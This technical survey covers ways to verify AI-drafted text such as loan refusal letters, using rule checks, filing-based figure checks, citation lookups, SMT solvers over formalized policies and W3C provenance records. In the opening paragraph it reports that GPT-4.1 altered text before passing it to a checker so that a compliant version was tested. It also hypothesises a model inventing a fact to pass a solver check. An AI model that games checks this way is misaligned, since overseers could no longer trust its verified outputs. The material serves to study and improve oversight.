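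In all 23 of NSVIF's wrong approvals, GPT-4.1 had altered the text while passing it to the checking program, so the program tested a version that followed the instruction. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should therefore pass the letter to the checker. Of the 18 wrong rejections, 12 came from the model's judgements of topic or tone. NSVIF also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, it did worse than the single judge because the model often treated questions of topic as if a keyword search could answer them. A lender can avoid much of this risk because it knows its rules in advance and can have an engineer write and test the programs once.

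Specific error messages help a model correct its output. Su and colleagues took nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow and told the model which constraint it had broken. It corrected all nine texts in fewer than five rounds. When they told it only that the text had failed, three were still wrong after 15 rounds.

### Checking figures against company filings

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, built a checker for numerical claims about companies. In the United States, listed companies file accounts in which machine-readable tags identify each figure, its period and its unit. VeriFin takes a question and a model's answer, and checks the answer in four steps:

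1. A language model proposes which figures the question requires and how to combine them.
2. Software finds each figure in the filing and checks that it has the right meaning, period and unit.
3. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, and never from the answer it is checking.
4. It calculates the expected value and compares it with the answer.

For example, Apple's filing for 2025 lists research costs of $34,550 million and selling and administrative costs of $27,601 million, so an answer for total operating expenses should be $62,151 million. VeriFin accepts an answer $v$ if it differs from the expected value $\hat v$ by no more than a tolerance $\tau$:

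$$|\hat v - v|\le\tau$$

The tolerance is half a unit in the last place the filing reports, which is half a million dollars in this example. If VeriFin cannot establish a figure or the formula, it abstains.

Hall and colleagues tested it on answers from six models to three sets of questions. Across these 18 combinations, it accepted no answer known to be wrong. The counts for the strongest model, GPT-5.5, also show the cost:

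| Question set | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Abstentions | Wrong answers accepted by VeriFin | Wrong answers accepted by a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600) | 560 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| FinanceBench (67) | 34 | 6 | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| TAT-DQA (403) | 282 | 28 | 80 | 0 | 31 |

At most three of GPT-5.5's 600 answers on XBRLFiling were wrong, and VeriFin rejected 37 correct answers to catch them. VeriFin was far more useful with a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, which got about 460 of the same questions wrong. A model judge accepted 456 wrong answers.

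The zeros are also less certain in the smaller tests. On FinanceBench, VeriFin accepted only ten of Llama's answers. All ten were correct, but that is compatible with a true precision as low as 69%. XBRLFiling also favours VeriFin, because the researchers built its questions from the same declared calculations that VeriFin can use as formulas.

Many of the errors arose before the arithmetic, in selecting the figures. VeriFin rejected one correct answer for 2025 because it had selected figures for 2026, and it confused the value of a company's property before depreciation with the value after it. A lender's task is easier because it has one current application and a few formulas that it chose itself. But it could still confuse gross and net income if its records contained both.

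VeriFin's error messages also seemed to help models correct their answers. On XBRLFiling, Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3% of its rejected answers after one detailed message, compared with 6.5% after a general request to try again. However, Hall and colleagues measured the two rates on different sets of errors, so the comparison was not controlled.

### Whether a cited source exists

A reference check looks up the cited item in a register. As part of their test of invented references, Rao and colleagues wrote a small program to catch invented web addresses. It tries to open each address and, if the page isn't found, searches the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A page with an archived copy has probably gone offline, while one without a copy probably never existed.

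Three models then used the program to correct their own citations. The share of addresses that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate count classed 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses as probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6%. The program could not classify 10–20% of addresses, often because a website blocked automated visits or required payment. In a preliminary test, a smaller model kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

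References are easier to check against a closed collection, because any cited paper missing from it is an error. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that searches a group's own papers. Ordinary code looks up each paper's identifier, and another check flags any paper in the answer that none of the system's searches returned. When the researchers asked it about 300 papers they had made up, the system never cited one as part of its collection.

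But these checks do not detect when the assistant gives a real identifier for the wrong paper. The assistant might open that paper and quote it accurately, and every check would pass. Fischer and colleagues let the model request papers by title because a person reading the log can recognise a wrong title more easily than a wrong string of digits. A lender could also print the heading of each policy section next to its number.

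### The refusal letter

The lender's checks might give these results, before and after an employee corrects the letter's facts:

| Check | Original letter | Corrected letter |
|---|---|---|
| The reason is on the permitted list | Pass | Pass |
| Every rule cites an existing policy section | Fail: no section for the employment rule | Pass |
| Late payments match the credit report | Fail: three in the letter, one in the report | Pass |
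| The ratio equals payments divided by income | Fail: 52% in the letter, 47% by calculation | Pass |

The reference check would not catch the employment rule if the model had attached a real section number to it. A grounding check would then have to compare the rule with the text of that section.

The calculation has to use the lender's records, because the figures in a letter can agree with each other and still be wrong. If the letter gave the monthly payments as 2,600 and the ratio as 52%, its figures would agree, since 2,600 / 5,000 is 52%. But the recorded payments are 2,350, which makes the ratio 47%, and a five-point difference is too large to be rounding. Rounding can cause a different error near the 43% limit. An applicant with a ratio of 43.4% is above the limit, but a letter in whole percentages would say that 43% is higher than 43%. The software should compare the unrounded ratio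 with the limit and print enough decimals to show the difference.

To run these checks on free prose, software also has to work out that "52%" refers to the debt ratio. It is simpler to have the model fill in named fields, then have software check them and build the factual sentences from them. If the model writes the prose separately, the field might contain 47% and the letter 52%. Better still, the software can copy the numbers from the records so that the model cannot change them.

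The corrected letter has every required field, cites a real policy section and gives the right figures. Its stated reason, the debt ratio, is on the permitted list. The letter passes all four checks even though that reason is wrong, because none of them compares it with the scoring record. This comparison would be easy to program, but someone has to think of the rule and give the software access to the record.

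The four checks also cannot show whether the policy, which has an exception for savings, allowed a refusal based on the ratio alone. Testing this requires the policy in a form that software can evaluate.

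## Constraint checks against rules written as logic

Before software can check a refusal letter against the lender's policy, someone has to translate the policy into logic. Language models can now draft this translation, a task known as autoformalization. They can also translate the letter, and an SMT solver then checks whether the letter's conclusion fits the rules. The solver rarely makes mistakes, and most errors come from the translations or from people overinterpreting its result.

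### From a policy to formal rules

A formal policy consists of a vocabulary and a set of rules. The vocabulary lists the variables, each with a type and a plain description. The lender's debt-ratio policy needs monthly income $y$, monthly debt payments $d$, savings $s$, the ratio $r$, and a true-or-false variable $R$, which is true if the policy requires a refusal because of the ratio. Two rules connect them:

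$$r=\frac{d}{y},\qquad R\leftrightarrow(r>0.43\ \land\ s<6d)$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and", and the double arrow means "exactly when". A one-way arrow from the conditions to $R$ would require a refusal when both conditions hold but leave every other case open, so the rule could never show that a refusal on this ground was wrong.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how Amazon's commercial product Automated Reasoning checks builds such rules from a policy document. Software splits the document into pieces, and a language model translates each piece into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. If the syntax is wrong, the software sends the error back to the model to fix. It then merges variables with similar descriptions, so that "monthly debt" on one page and "debt payments" on another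 don't become separate variables. From one 274-page document, the system produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

Few people could review that many formulas, so the system also displays each rule in structured English. It generates the English from fixed templates, because a model's paraphrase might hide an error in the rule. The system flags unused variables and contradictory rules, and uses the solver to generate test cases.

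To check an answer, a language model translates it into premises and a conclusion, using only the policy's vocabulary. Suppose the letter reads, "Your debt payments are 2,350 a month and your income is 5,000, so our debt-ratio policy requires us to refuse." The premises are $d=2{,}350$ and $y=5{,}000$, and the conclusion is $R$.

### What the solver decides

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic statements and looks for values that make them all true at once. If it finds such values, the statements are satisfiable, and it returns the values as an example. If it proves that none exist, the statements are unsatisfiable. It can also run out of time without an answer.

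Let $M$ be the rules, $P$ the premises and $C$ the conclusion. The conclusion is consistent with the rules and premises if $M\land P\land C$ is satisfiable. The rules and premises entail the conclusion if $M\land P\land\neg C$ is unsatisfiable, meaning that there is no possible situation in which the rules and premises hold and the conclusion is false.

For the invented applicant, whose payments over six months come to 14,100, the result depends on what the premises include about her savings:

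| Premises | Can $R$ be true? | Can $R$ be false? | Verdict on "the policy requires refusal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings not stated | Yes | Yes | Consistent, but does not follow |
| Savings of 10,000 | Yes | No | Follows |
| Savings of 20,000 | No | Yes | Contradicts the rules |
| Ratio stated as 52% | No | No | The premises contradict the rules |

Her file does not record her savings, so the first row applies. The solver can return an example of each possibility, such as savings of zero, where the policy requires a refusal, and savings of 20,000, where it does not. The lender then knows that it has to find out her savings. A checker that tested only for consistency would pass the letter.

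The last row describes the original letter, which gave a ratio of 52% alongside figures that make it 47%. Software has to look for such contradictions first, because in logic every conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

The solver also assumes the premises are true. If the letter listed the applicant's savings as 10,000, the refusal would follow from the rules, even though nothing in her file supports that figure. The premises must therefore come from the lender's records or pass a grounding check before they reach the solver.

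An and colleagues give an example in which two language models treated an answer that was consistent with the rules as if it followed from them. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but pay a $10 processing fee and then 10% tax. Visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission, but this reduces the senior discount to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot says no. She would pay $35.75 without credits, but $35.34 with $15 of credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's answer, and Opus dismissed the credits because of the smaller discount. The solver found that she could visit by buying credits.

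### Food-benefit notices in California

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) applies a solver to notices about CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. When a county refuses or stops the benefit, it must send the claimant a notice explaining the legal basis. The researchers reconstructed 50 notices from published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. OpenAI's o1 model translated the state's regulations and the counties' explanations into logic, and each rule kept its section number.

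In the worked case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The rule was a one-way implication: if gross income exceeds the limit, the applicant is not eligible. The solver found the rule, the facts and the county's decision consistent.

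The researchers then changed only the decision, to "eligible". The statements now contradicted each other, and the solver returned an unsatisfiable core, a small set of statements that cannot all be true together. Because each rule carries its section number, the core pointed to the section on gross income.

They made an inverted copy of every case in this way, for 100 tests in all. The system correctly classified 90% of the student cases and all the others. That makes 98% overall, though the paper reports 97.7%. The system did less well at finding the right provision. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.51 for income, 0.64 for student status, 0.72 for resources, 0.79 for residency and 0.83 for citizenship. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the cores consistently included the expected provision, so the low scores probably reflect extra provisions.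 For example, a core of three provisions that includes the right one scores 0.5.

Duplicate rules may have contributed. The paper prints the gross-income rule twice, under different section numbers, and the solver could have used either. A claimant preparing an appeal would still have to work out which provision applied.

The 98% is a weak guide to how well the system would find errors in real notices. Inverting the outcome creates one kind of error, a reason for refusal attached to an approval. An agency is more likely to use a wrong income figure, apply the wrong limit, miss an exemption or leave out the real reason, and the study tested none of these. It also used only cases that depended on a single provision, and it treated all 50 original notices as coherent although claimants had contested every one.

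Testing only for consistency also misses some errors. Suppose the man's income had been $1,000 and the county had stopped his benefits anyway. The solver would find no contradiction, because the printed rule applies only to incomes above the limit. The software could catch the error by adding the notice's claim that his income exceeds the limit as a separate statement. It could also check whether the rules imply that he is ineligible, which they would not.

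### Approvals by Amazon's checker

Automated Reasoning checks is software that tests whether an answer follows from the rules. To guard against mistranslation, it has three language models separately translate each answer into logic. For each pair of premises and conclusion, it calculates the share of translations that imply the same link between them. By default, it reports the translation as ambiguous if any of the three disagree. Otherwise it calls the answer "valid" if the conclusion follows from the rules, "satisfiable" if the conclusion is consistent with the rules but doesn't follow from them, "invalid" if the conclusion contradicts the rules, and "impossible" if the premises contradict the rules.

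An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Amazon Web Services, tested the system on 563 questions and answers about policy documents. The answer was correct in 377 of them, and in most of the rest they had created an error by removing a condition, reversing the answer or merging contradictory answers. They ran each item three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. No person had corrected the formal rules.

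The evaluation's main measure is soundness, which is one minus the share of all checked items that the system wrongly approves. The system wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. It approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, a recall of 14.9%. Of the 179 answers it approved in total, 10 (5.6%) were wrong.

Soundness looks high here partly because the system approves so little. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The comparison with language models acting as judges shows the same effect:

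| Checker | Soundness | Recall | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checker, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
| Amazon's checker, two of three agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 14 of 205 (6.8%) |
| Amazon's checker, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 of 344 (7.8%) |
| Model judge, three verdicts agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 of 396 (7.6%) |
| Model judge, one verdict | 97.9% | 35.4% | 35 of 435 (8.0%) |
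| Model judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 49 of 671 (7.3%) |
| Approves everything | 67.0% | 100% | 558 of 1,689 (33.0%) |
| Approves nothing | 100% | 0% | None |

With a single translation, Amazon's checker performed much like a model judge whose three verdicts had to agree. The judge with extended thinking approved more than three times as many correct answers as the full system, and only a slightly larger share of its approvals were wrong (7.3% versus 5.6%). That difference could easily be chance. Each item appears three times, so the ten wrong approvals may come from as few as four items.

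An and colleagues defend soundness because companies want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. They also argue that low recall only means more answers go to revision or to a person. How much extra work this creates depends on the mix of letters. Suppose a lender drafts 100,000 letters a year, 5% of them are wrong, and the benchmark's rates carry over. Amazon's checker would approve about 14,200 correct letters and 90 wrong ones, and leave about 86,000 for employees to review. The judge with extended thinking would approve about 52,200 correct letters and 440 wrong ones, and leave about 47,000. A lender might reasonably choose either, but it would need more than the soundness figures to decide.

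AWS's launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", but in the published test that figure matches only the soundness. The full system detected 14.9% of correct responses, and its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

LINC, an older method, had higher soundness than Amazon's checker, with one wrong approval out of 76. But it failed to translate the material in 696 of the 1,689 decisions.

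### Correcting the rules and revising the answers

Amazon's checker did better on Ryanair's refund policy after people corrected the formal rules. In An and colleagues' test of 62 items, recall rose from 25.0% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from 2 out of 13 to none out of 20. With only 20 approvals, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 14%. Only about a third of the items were kept out of the correction work, so some of the gain may come from fitting the rules to the test.

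The corrections took several hours, and many required deciding what the policy meant. For example, the policy offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but does not make clear whether a passenger who travelled anyway can claim it. No translation method can settle that question, because the airline has to decide it.

The checker can also send its findings back to the model that wrote the answer. An and colleagues found that three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% on corrected policies from six businesses. On the main benchmark, whose rules were not corrected, the share rose only from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and to 23.6% after ten. Answers that were merely consistent with the rules were among the easiest to fix, because the solver's examples show which condition is missing. Revision never fixed an answer whose premises contradicted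 the rules.

These are the checker's own approvals, so they don't establish that the revised answers were correct. When a panel of model judges reassessed the benchmark answers after ten rounds, the checker's soundness was 89.9%. This implies the panel rejected roughly two in five of the answers the checker had approved, though the panel also makes mistakes. The checker was still more cautious than the alternatives. Of 14 questions the documents could not answer, it eventually approved an answer to one, while the other methods approved answers to between 9 and 14.

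When a model revises the refusal letter, it could invent the missing fact. The solver would report that refusal follows if the applicant's savings are below 14,100. The model could then add the sentence "Your savings are below 14,100", and the letter would pass the check. The software should send the solver's finding to an employee instead of back to the model.

### Letting the rules make the decision

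A lender that already has the applicant's data in structured form can skip translating the letter. It can run the formal rules directly on her records and use a language model only to word the result. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compare a rule engine of this kind with frontier language models. All three work for Aethis, which sells the engine.

They concentrate on nested exceptions. In one invented law, a spacecraft pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence ($A$). People aged 60 or over are exempt ($B$), but not for orbital missions ($C$), and anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt ($D$). The engine reduces this to one formula, and a pilot qualifies if it is true:

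$$A\lor(B\land\neg C)\lor D$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or". A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through $D$. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this pilot every time, apparently because it treated the experience exemption as if it depended on age.

The engine gave the expected answer in all 225 test cases, which covered this law, two requirements for British citizenship and an insurance policy. But Aethis wrote the rules used as the standard, and the engine runs those same rules. The perfect score therefore shows that the engine runs the rules correctly, but it is not evidence that the rules match the law.

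The language models' results are more informative because they changed while the test stayed the same. Between March and April 2026, Opus 4.6 went from 61 to 67 correct answers out of 68 on the spacecraft law, with the same model name and prompt. Chance is unlikely to explain the gain, because in March the model failed all 70 repeat attempts at the seven cases it got wrong. GPT-5.4 rose from 96.6% to 100% on the insurance cases, although the second test included 16 extra cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60 on the spacecraft law, a change small enough to be noise.

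These changes were mostly improvements, and all of these models are now out of date. But a bank that tested a model in March would have had no notice that it had changed by April. Such changes also make it harder to rerun an old decision, whereas a file of formal rules changes only when someone edits it.

Better prompting did not solve the problem in the March tests. When Simpson and colleagues told Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately, its wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but it wrongly approved 20 people. They tried only one such prompt.

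An outside test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. A language model extracted the facts from each text, and the engine then applied the rules. Together they got 900 cases right (94.8%). Used alone, Sonnet 4.6 got 871 right and Opus 4.7 got 879. GPT-5.4 got only 595, largely because of the prompt format. On one task its accuracy rose from 54% to 93% when the researchers removed the worked examples from the prompt.

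The engine's advantage over the Claude models came mainly from three tasks that Aethis had picked because they combine several conditions. The engine got 96 of the 99 cases in these tasks right, compared with 75 for Sonnet and 88 for Opus, but the researchers had seen these cases while adjusting their system. On six tasks chosen at random, the engine got 804 of 850 cases right, Sonnet 796 and Opus 791, and neither model's difference from the engine was statistically significant. Formal rules seem to help most with layered conditions and exceptions, and much less with classifying a single clause.

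Simpson and colleagues state that the engine guarantees only that it executes the rules. If an engineer left the savings exception out of the lender's policy, the engine would wrongly refuse the same applicants every time and keep a complete record of the rule it had applied.

### Translation errors

Models translating text into logic tend to drop conditions, reverse an implication or put a "not" in the wrong place. The food-benefit study contains an example. The regulation requires a student to meet at least one exemption to be eligible. The paper's formula is "if the applicant is a student, the applicant has an exemption", which leaves out eligibility. This formula contradicts the facts for any student without an exemption, whether the county approves or refuses the application. A correct version would be "if the applicant is a student and has no exemption, the applicant is not eligible".

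A small error in translating a rule into logic can change the decision. If a model translates the lender's "above 43%" as "43% or more", the lender may refuse an applicant who reduces her payments to exactly 43% of her income, even though its policy does not require a refusal. A syntax check cannot find the mistake because the formula is valid logic.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to test translations of rules into logic without a correct version to compare them with. A model translates a rule into logic, the formula back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the first and last formulas are equivalent by searching for a case in which they differ. If it finds one, a model identifies the step that went wrong and another model call repairs it.

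They applied this to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before repair, the two formulas were equivalent for 45–67% of the rules, depending on the model and the subject, and after repair for 79–95%. The best results came from using GPT-5.2 for the translations and Claude to find the faulty step. When GPT-5.2 checked its own work, it identified the first translation as faulty in most cases, partly because it was instructed to examine that step first.

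Equivalence does not prove that a translation is right. Suppose the first formula leaves out the savings exception. The English version will be "refuse applicants with a ratio above 43%", the second formula will match the first, and the error will pass. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate classifier to compare the original rules with the English versions. Across all their tests, it flagged a change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that had passed and 29% of those that had failed. The classifier is unreliable on legal text, so these figures are rough. Amazon's use of three translations has a similar weakness, because all three models may misread a sentence in the same way.

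The more recent *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a model's translation using a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand, rather than a second model. Software derives the possible readings of a sentence from this grammar, turns them into formulas, and accepts the translation only if a solver finds it equivalent to one of them. A sentence may have several legitimate readings. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a possibly different one.

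Clark and Katz used the method to filter translations before a program answered logic puzzles from them. On three benchmarks, every answer the system gave was correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions. One uncertain sentence was enough to block a whole puzzle. The sentences were short and artificial. The method's logic has no arithmetic, so it cannot express a 43% limit.

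The grammar can also permit a reading that nobody intends. In a few cases the system accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P". A policy sentence such as "Some applicants are not eligible" would then exclude every applicant.

Clark and Katz found that a model repaired far more rejected translations when it was shown the permitted formulas. When told only to try again, it fixed 4.8% of 500 translations within three attempts. It fixed 22.8% when given a short diagnosis and 62.6% when shown the formulas. But a model that has seen the formulas may just copy one, and that one may not be the reading the policy's writer intended.

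These methods help find rules that need attention. For a policy as short as the lender's, it is cheaper to have an employee read every formula and test it on known cases, including one with a ratio of exactly 43% and one with savings of exactly 14,100.

### From the verdict to the letter

A language model often puts the solver's result into words, and it can misstate that result. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, point out that a proof of the solver's verdict does not cover the sentence that the user reads. In their tests under normal conditions, four of the five models always reported the verdict correctly, and the fifth got it wrong in 4 of 240 cases. But other text in a model's input can lead it to state the opposite conclusion, sometimes right after it has quoted the correct verdict.

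Their remedy is to have ordinary software compute the conclusion from the verdict and print it, so that the model cannot alter it. For the refusal letter, the lender would write a fixed sentence for each possible verdict. The sentence for a refusal that the policy permits but does not require needs the most care, because "this refusal is consistent with our policy" is true but sounds like "our policy requires this refusal".

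### Legal rules that resist formalization

Some rules are hard to translate into logic because their parts are far apart in the text. The opening of Ryanair's policy denies a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage grants one to passengers whom the airline refused to board. A human reader would see the second rule as an exception to the first, but the model translated both as absolute rules, which contradict each other for a passenger refused boarding. Laws also define terms in one section and use them in another. The method of Amrollahi and colleagues can miss these connections because it translates each rule separately.

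In the study, 26 rules still failed for at least one of the models after every repair method had been tried. Some contained exceptions or several nested conditions. Others had a numerical threshold that depended on another fact, and the models tended to keep the number but omit the dependency. In a few, the vocabulary lacked a concept that the rule needed, so each translation substituted a different one.

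The worked food-benefit case has a threshold of this kind. The hearing record gives two income limits for a household of one, $1,354 under the ordinary rule and $2,082 for households in a special category. The study's formula has a single limit based only on household size. This made no difference to a man with an income of $2,678.41, which is above both limits, but the outcome for someone with an income of $1,700 would depend on a category that the formula does not include.

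Other rules call for judgement, which a better translation into logic would not replace. CalFresh counts only income that a claimant "reasonably anticipates" receiving. At his hearing, the man said that his unemployment benefits might end that month. Without them his income would have been $728.11, well below both limits. The solver was given $2,678.41, which included the benefits, as a fact. An official had therefore already decided whether to count them, and that decision might have determined the outcome. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that their rules cannot fully capture such open standards or an official's discretion.

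A formal system can represent this kind of judgement as a true-or-false variable that a named person has to fill in. The solver can then work out what follows from that value, but it can't check whether the person was right.

The duty to give accurate reasons for refusing credit can be partly formalized. Software can compare the stated reason with the scoring record, but a person must judge whether the wording is "specific" enough for Regulation B.

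## Provenance: recording where each statement came from

A letter passes or fails a check based on the versions of the policy, file and model in use at the time. If the applicant complains a year later, the lender needs the letter's provenance, a record of those versions and of the source of each sentence. *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as a record of who and what took part in producing, influencing or delivering a piece of data.

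An applicant can use a citation such as "credit report, page 2" to find the source, but she can't tell from it which version of the report the model received or whether an employee later changed the model's sentence.

Training-data attribution, a separate field of research, tries to find the training documents that made a model more likely to write something. A lender that rents a commercial model does not have the model's training text, so a letter's provenance begins with the material the model received when it wrote the letter. A model card, in which a developer describes a model, is no substitute. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a card describes the release, while the system in use may have changed through further training, new prompts or a different document collection.

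An accurate record of where a statement came from doesn't prove that the statement is true. If the credit bureau confused two people and recorded a late payment that the applicant never made, the record will lead from the letter to the bureau's mistake. The record is still useful, because the applicant knows whom to ask for a correction. Once the bureau has corrected the report, the lender can search its records for other letters that relied on the same entry.

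### The W3C PROV model

PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a single claim. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

In the refusal letter example, the credit report and each claim are entities, the drafting run is an activity, and the lender, its employees and its software are agents. Because an entity has fixed aspects, two versions of the lending policy are two entities, and PROV has a relation that marks one as a revision of the other. A record that lists only "the lending policy" would not show whether the limit was 40% or 43% when the model drafted the letter.

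Suppose the model wrote that the applicant's debt payments were 52% of her income, and an employee changed the figure to 47%. In PROV's notation, part of the record might be:

```
used(drafting-run, application)
used(drafting-run, credit-report)
wasGeneratedBy(claim-3-v1, drafting-run)
wasDerivedFrom(claim-3-v1, credit-report)
wasGeneratedBy(claim-3-v2, employee-edit)
wasDerivedFrom(claim-3-v2, claim-3-v1)
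wasAttributedTo(claim-3-v2, employee-219)
```

PROV treats the original sentence and the corrected one as separate entities, so the correction does not erase the error. PROV can also record that one agent acted on behalf of another, in which case the second agent keeps some responsibility for the outcome. A lender could record that the drafting software acted on the lender's behalf.

Use and derivation are easy to confuse. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting would not normally count as derived from it. In the same way, a drafting run may use a policy passage that has no effect on a particular sentence. PROV doesn't specify when a derivation exists, so the reliability of a "wasDerivedFrom" statement depends on the method used to produce it. For this reason, W3C also lets a set of provenance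 statements, called a bundle, have its own provenance, so a reader can look up who wrote it and when.

### Extensions for language models

PROV predates large language models and has no specific terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent and each call to a model as an activity. The call uses a prompt and a model, recorded with its name, provider and settings. It generates a response, which the record attributes to the agent. The agent's tools, such as a database search, are also activities, linked to the model calls that informed them.

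The accompanying software records most of this automatically. A programmer adds one line above the code for each tool and wraps the model in a small program that saves every prompt and response.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated provenance recording on metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A physics simulation predicts the results of different settings for the next layer of metal, another program scores them, and GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice affects later layers, so one bad answer can spoil much of the part. With the record, an engineer can trace a faulty layer back to the prompt and response behind it. The evaluation was preliminary and did not measure how often tracing finds the right cause. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

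The extension leaves two gaps for a lender. The software records only an agent's identifier and name, although the data model can also store the versions of the agent's tools and other settings. The software also treats each response as one object, so a lender that wanted to trace single claims would have to add them as separate objects.

PROV also has no relation for support. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, proposes nine relations, of which only "support" and "contradict" have no counterpart in PROV. PROV records how things came about, while these two relations compare the content of two things. In the loan case, a branch employee's note that the applicant "seems risky" could influence a refusal without supporting any stated reason for it. Her debt ratio might support a refusal under the policy, depending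 on her savings, even though the score depended mainly on something else.

Wang and colleagues also change the meaning of invalidation. In PROV, an entity is invalid when it no longer exists. A withdrawn policy still exists in the lender's archive, so they use the term for a source that remains on file but that nobody should rely on any more.

### Building a record for one claim

A lender could attach a record to each claim in six steps:

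1. Software splits the draft into claims and gives each one an identifier.
2. It links each claim to exact places in the sources.
3. It stores the version of each source document and a hash of its contents.
4. It adds the model's version, the full prompt and the settings.
5. It adds the result of each check, with the version of the checker.
6. It signs the whole record.

The identifier has to refer to fixed wording. If someone edits the sentence, the software should create a new version instead of overwriting the old one. *ProvenAI* describes a pipeline that applies a similar rule to the model's output. The pipeline repairs common formatting errors before extracting the citations but keeps the raw text, so a later reader can tell the model's mistakes from those introduced by the repair.

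How to specify an exact place in a source depends on the kind of source. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) recommends recording the section, sentence and character range for prose, and the row, column and headings for a table. It also recommends recording the document's version separately from the version of the extraction software, because either can change without the other. For example, if an applicant's payslip is a scanned image, a new text-recognition program might read her income as 5,600 where the old one read 5,000, even though the payslip hasn't changed.

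A collection may contain the same passage several times. ProvenAI removed 464,067 duplicate passages from its collection, leaving 509,300, but kept the links to the original documents. A lender should do the same if a paragraph of its policy also appears in a staff handbook. Otherwise, when it amends the policy, nobody will know which letters relied on the copy in the handbook.

The link should also specify how the claim relates to the source. *TRACER* (2026) has a model attach a source identifier, an exact extract and a relation to every sentence it writes. The relations include quotation, compression (a summary) and inference. The 47% figure is an inference, so its extracts must contain the numbers needed to derive it. Software can check that each extract appears word for word in the source.

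A hash is a short code computed from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, identical files always give the same code, and any change to a file in practice gives a different one. If the lender produces a copy of its policy during a dispute, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the record. But nobody can rebuild a document from its hash, so the lender has to keep the document too. In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare (2026) propose a design for hospitals that would also log every update to the document collection, so that an auditor could establish what guidance the collection contained on the day of a recommendation. They have not built a prototype.

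The lender's software signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. In *Policy-Governed RAG*, Le Ray (2025) proposes a signed "receipt" for each answer and another for each new release of the system, which lists the release's document versions, policy versions and thresholds. The record for a letter could then refer to the release instead of repeating its details. This design is also untested, and Le Ray presents its performance figures as targets.

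### A sample record

This record covers the corrected sentence about the applicant's debt ratio. The identifiers and dates are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```
claim            letter-4471, claim 3, version 2
text             "Your debt payments are 47% of your monthly income."
replaces         version 1, which gave 52%
edited by        employee 219, 2 December 2026, 10:31

sources          application, version 1, field "monthly income": 5000
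                   hash 7d1e...c4
                 credit report, 28 November 2026, field "payments": 2350
                   hash b04a...19
relation         calculation: 2350 / 5000 = 0.47
link written by  calculation software, version 3

first draft      drafting run 88, 2 December 2026, 10:14
model            provider, model name and exact version
settings         temperature 0, prompt hash e93b...70
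supplied         application, credit report, policy version 6

checks           version 1: calculation failed
                 version 2: calculation passed
signature        lender's key 2026-B, covering all the lines above
```

The temperature setting controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. Recording a prompt's hash is enough only if the lender stores the prompt itself elsewhere.

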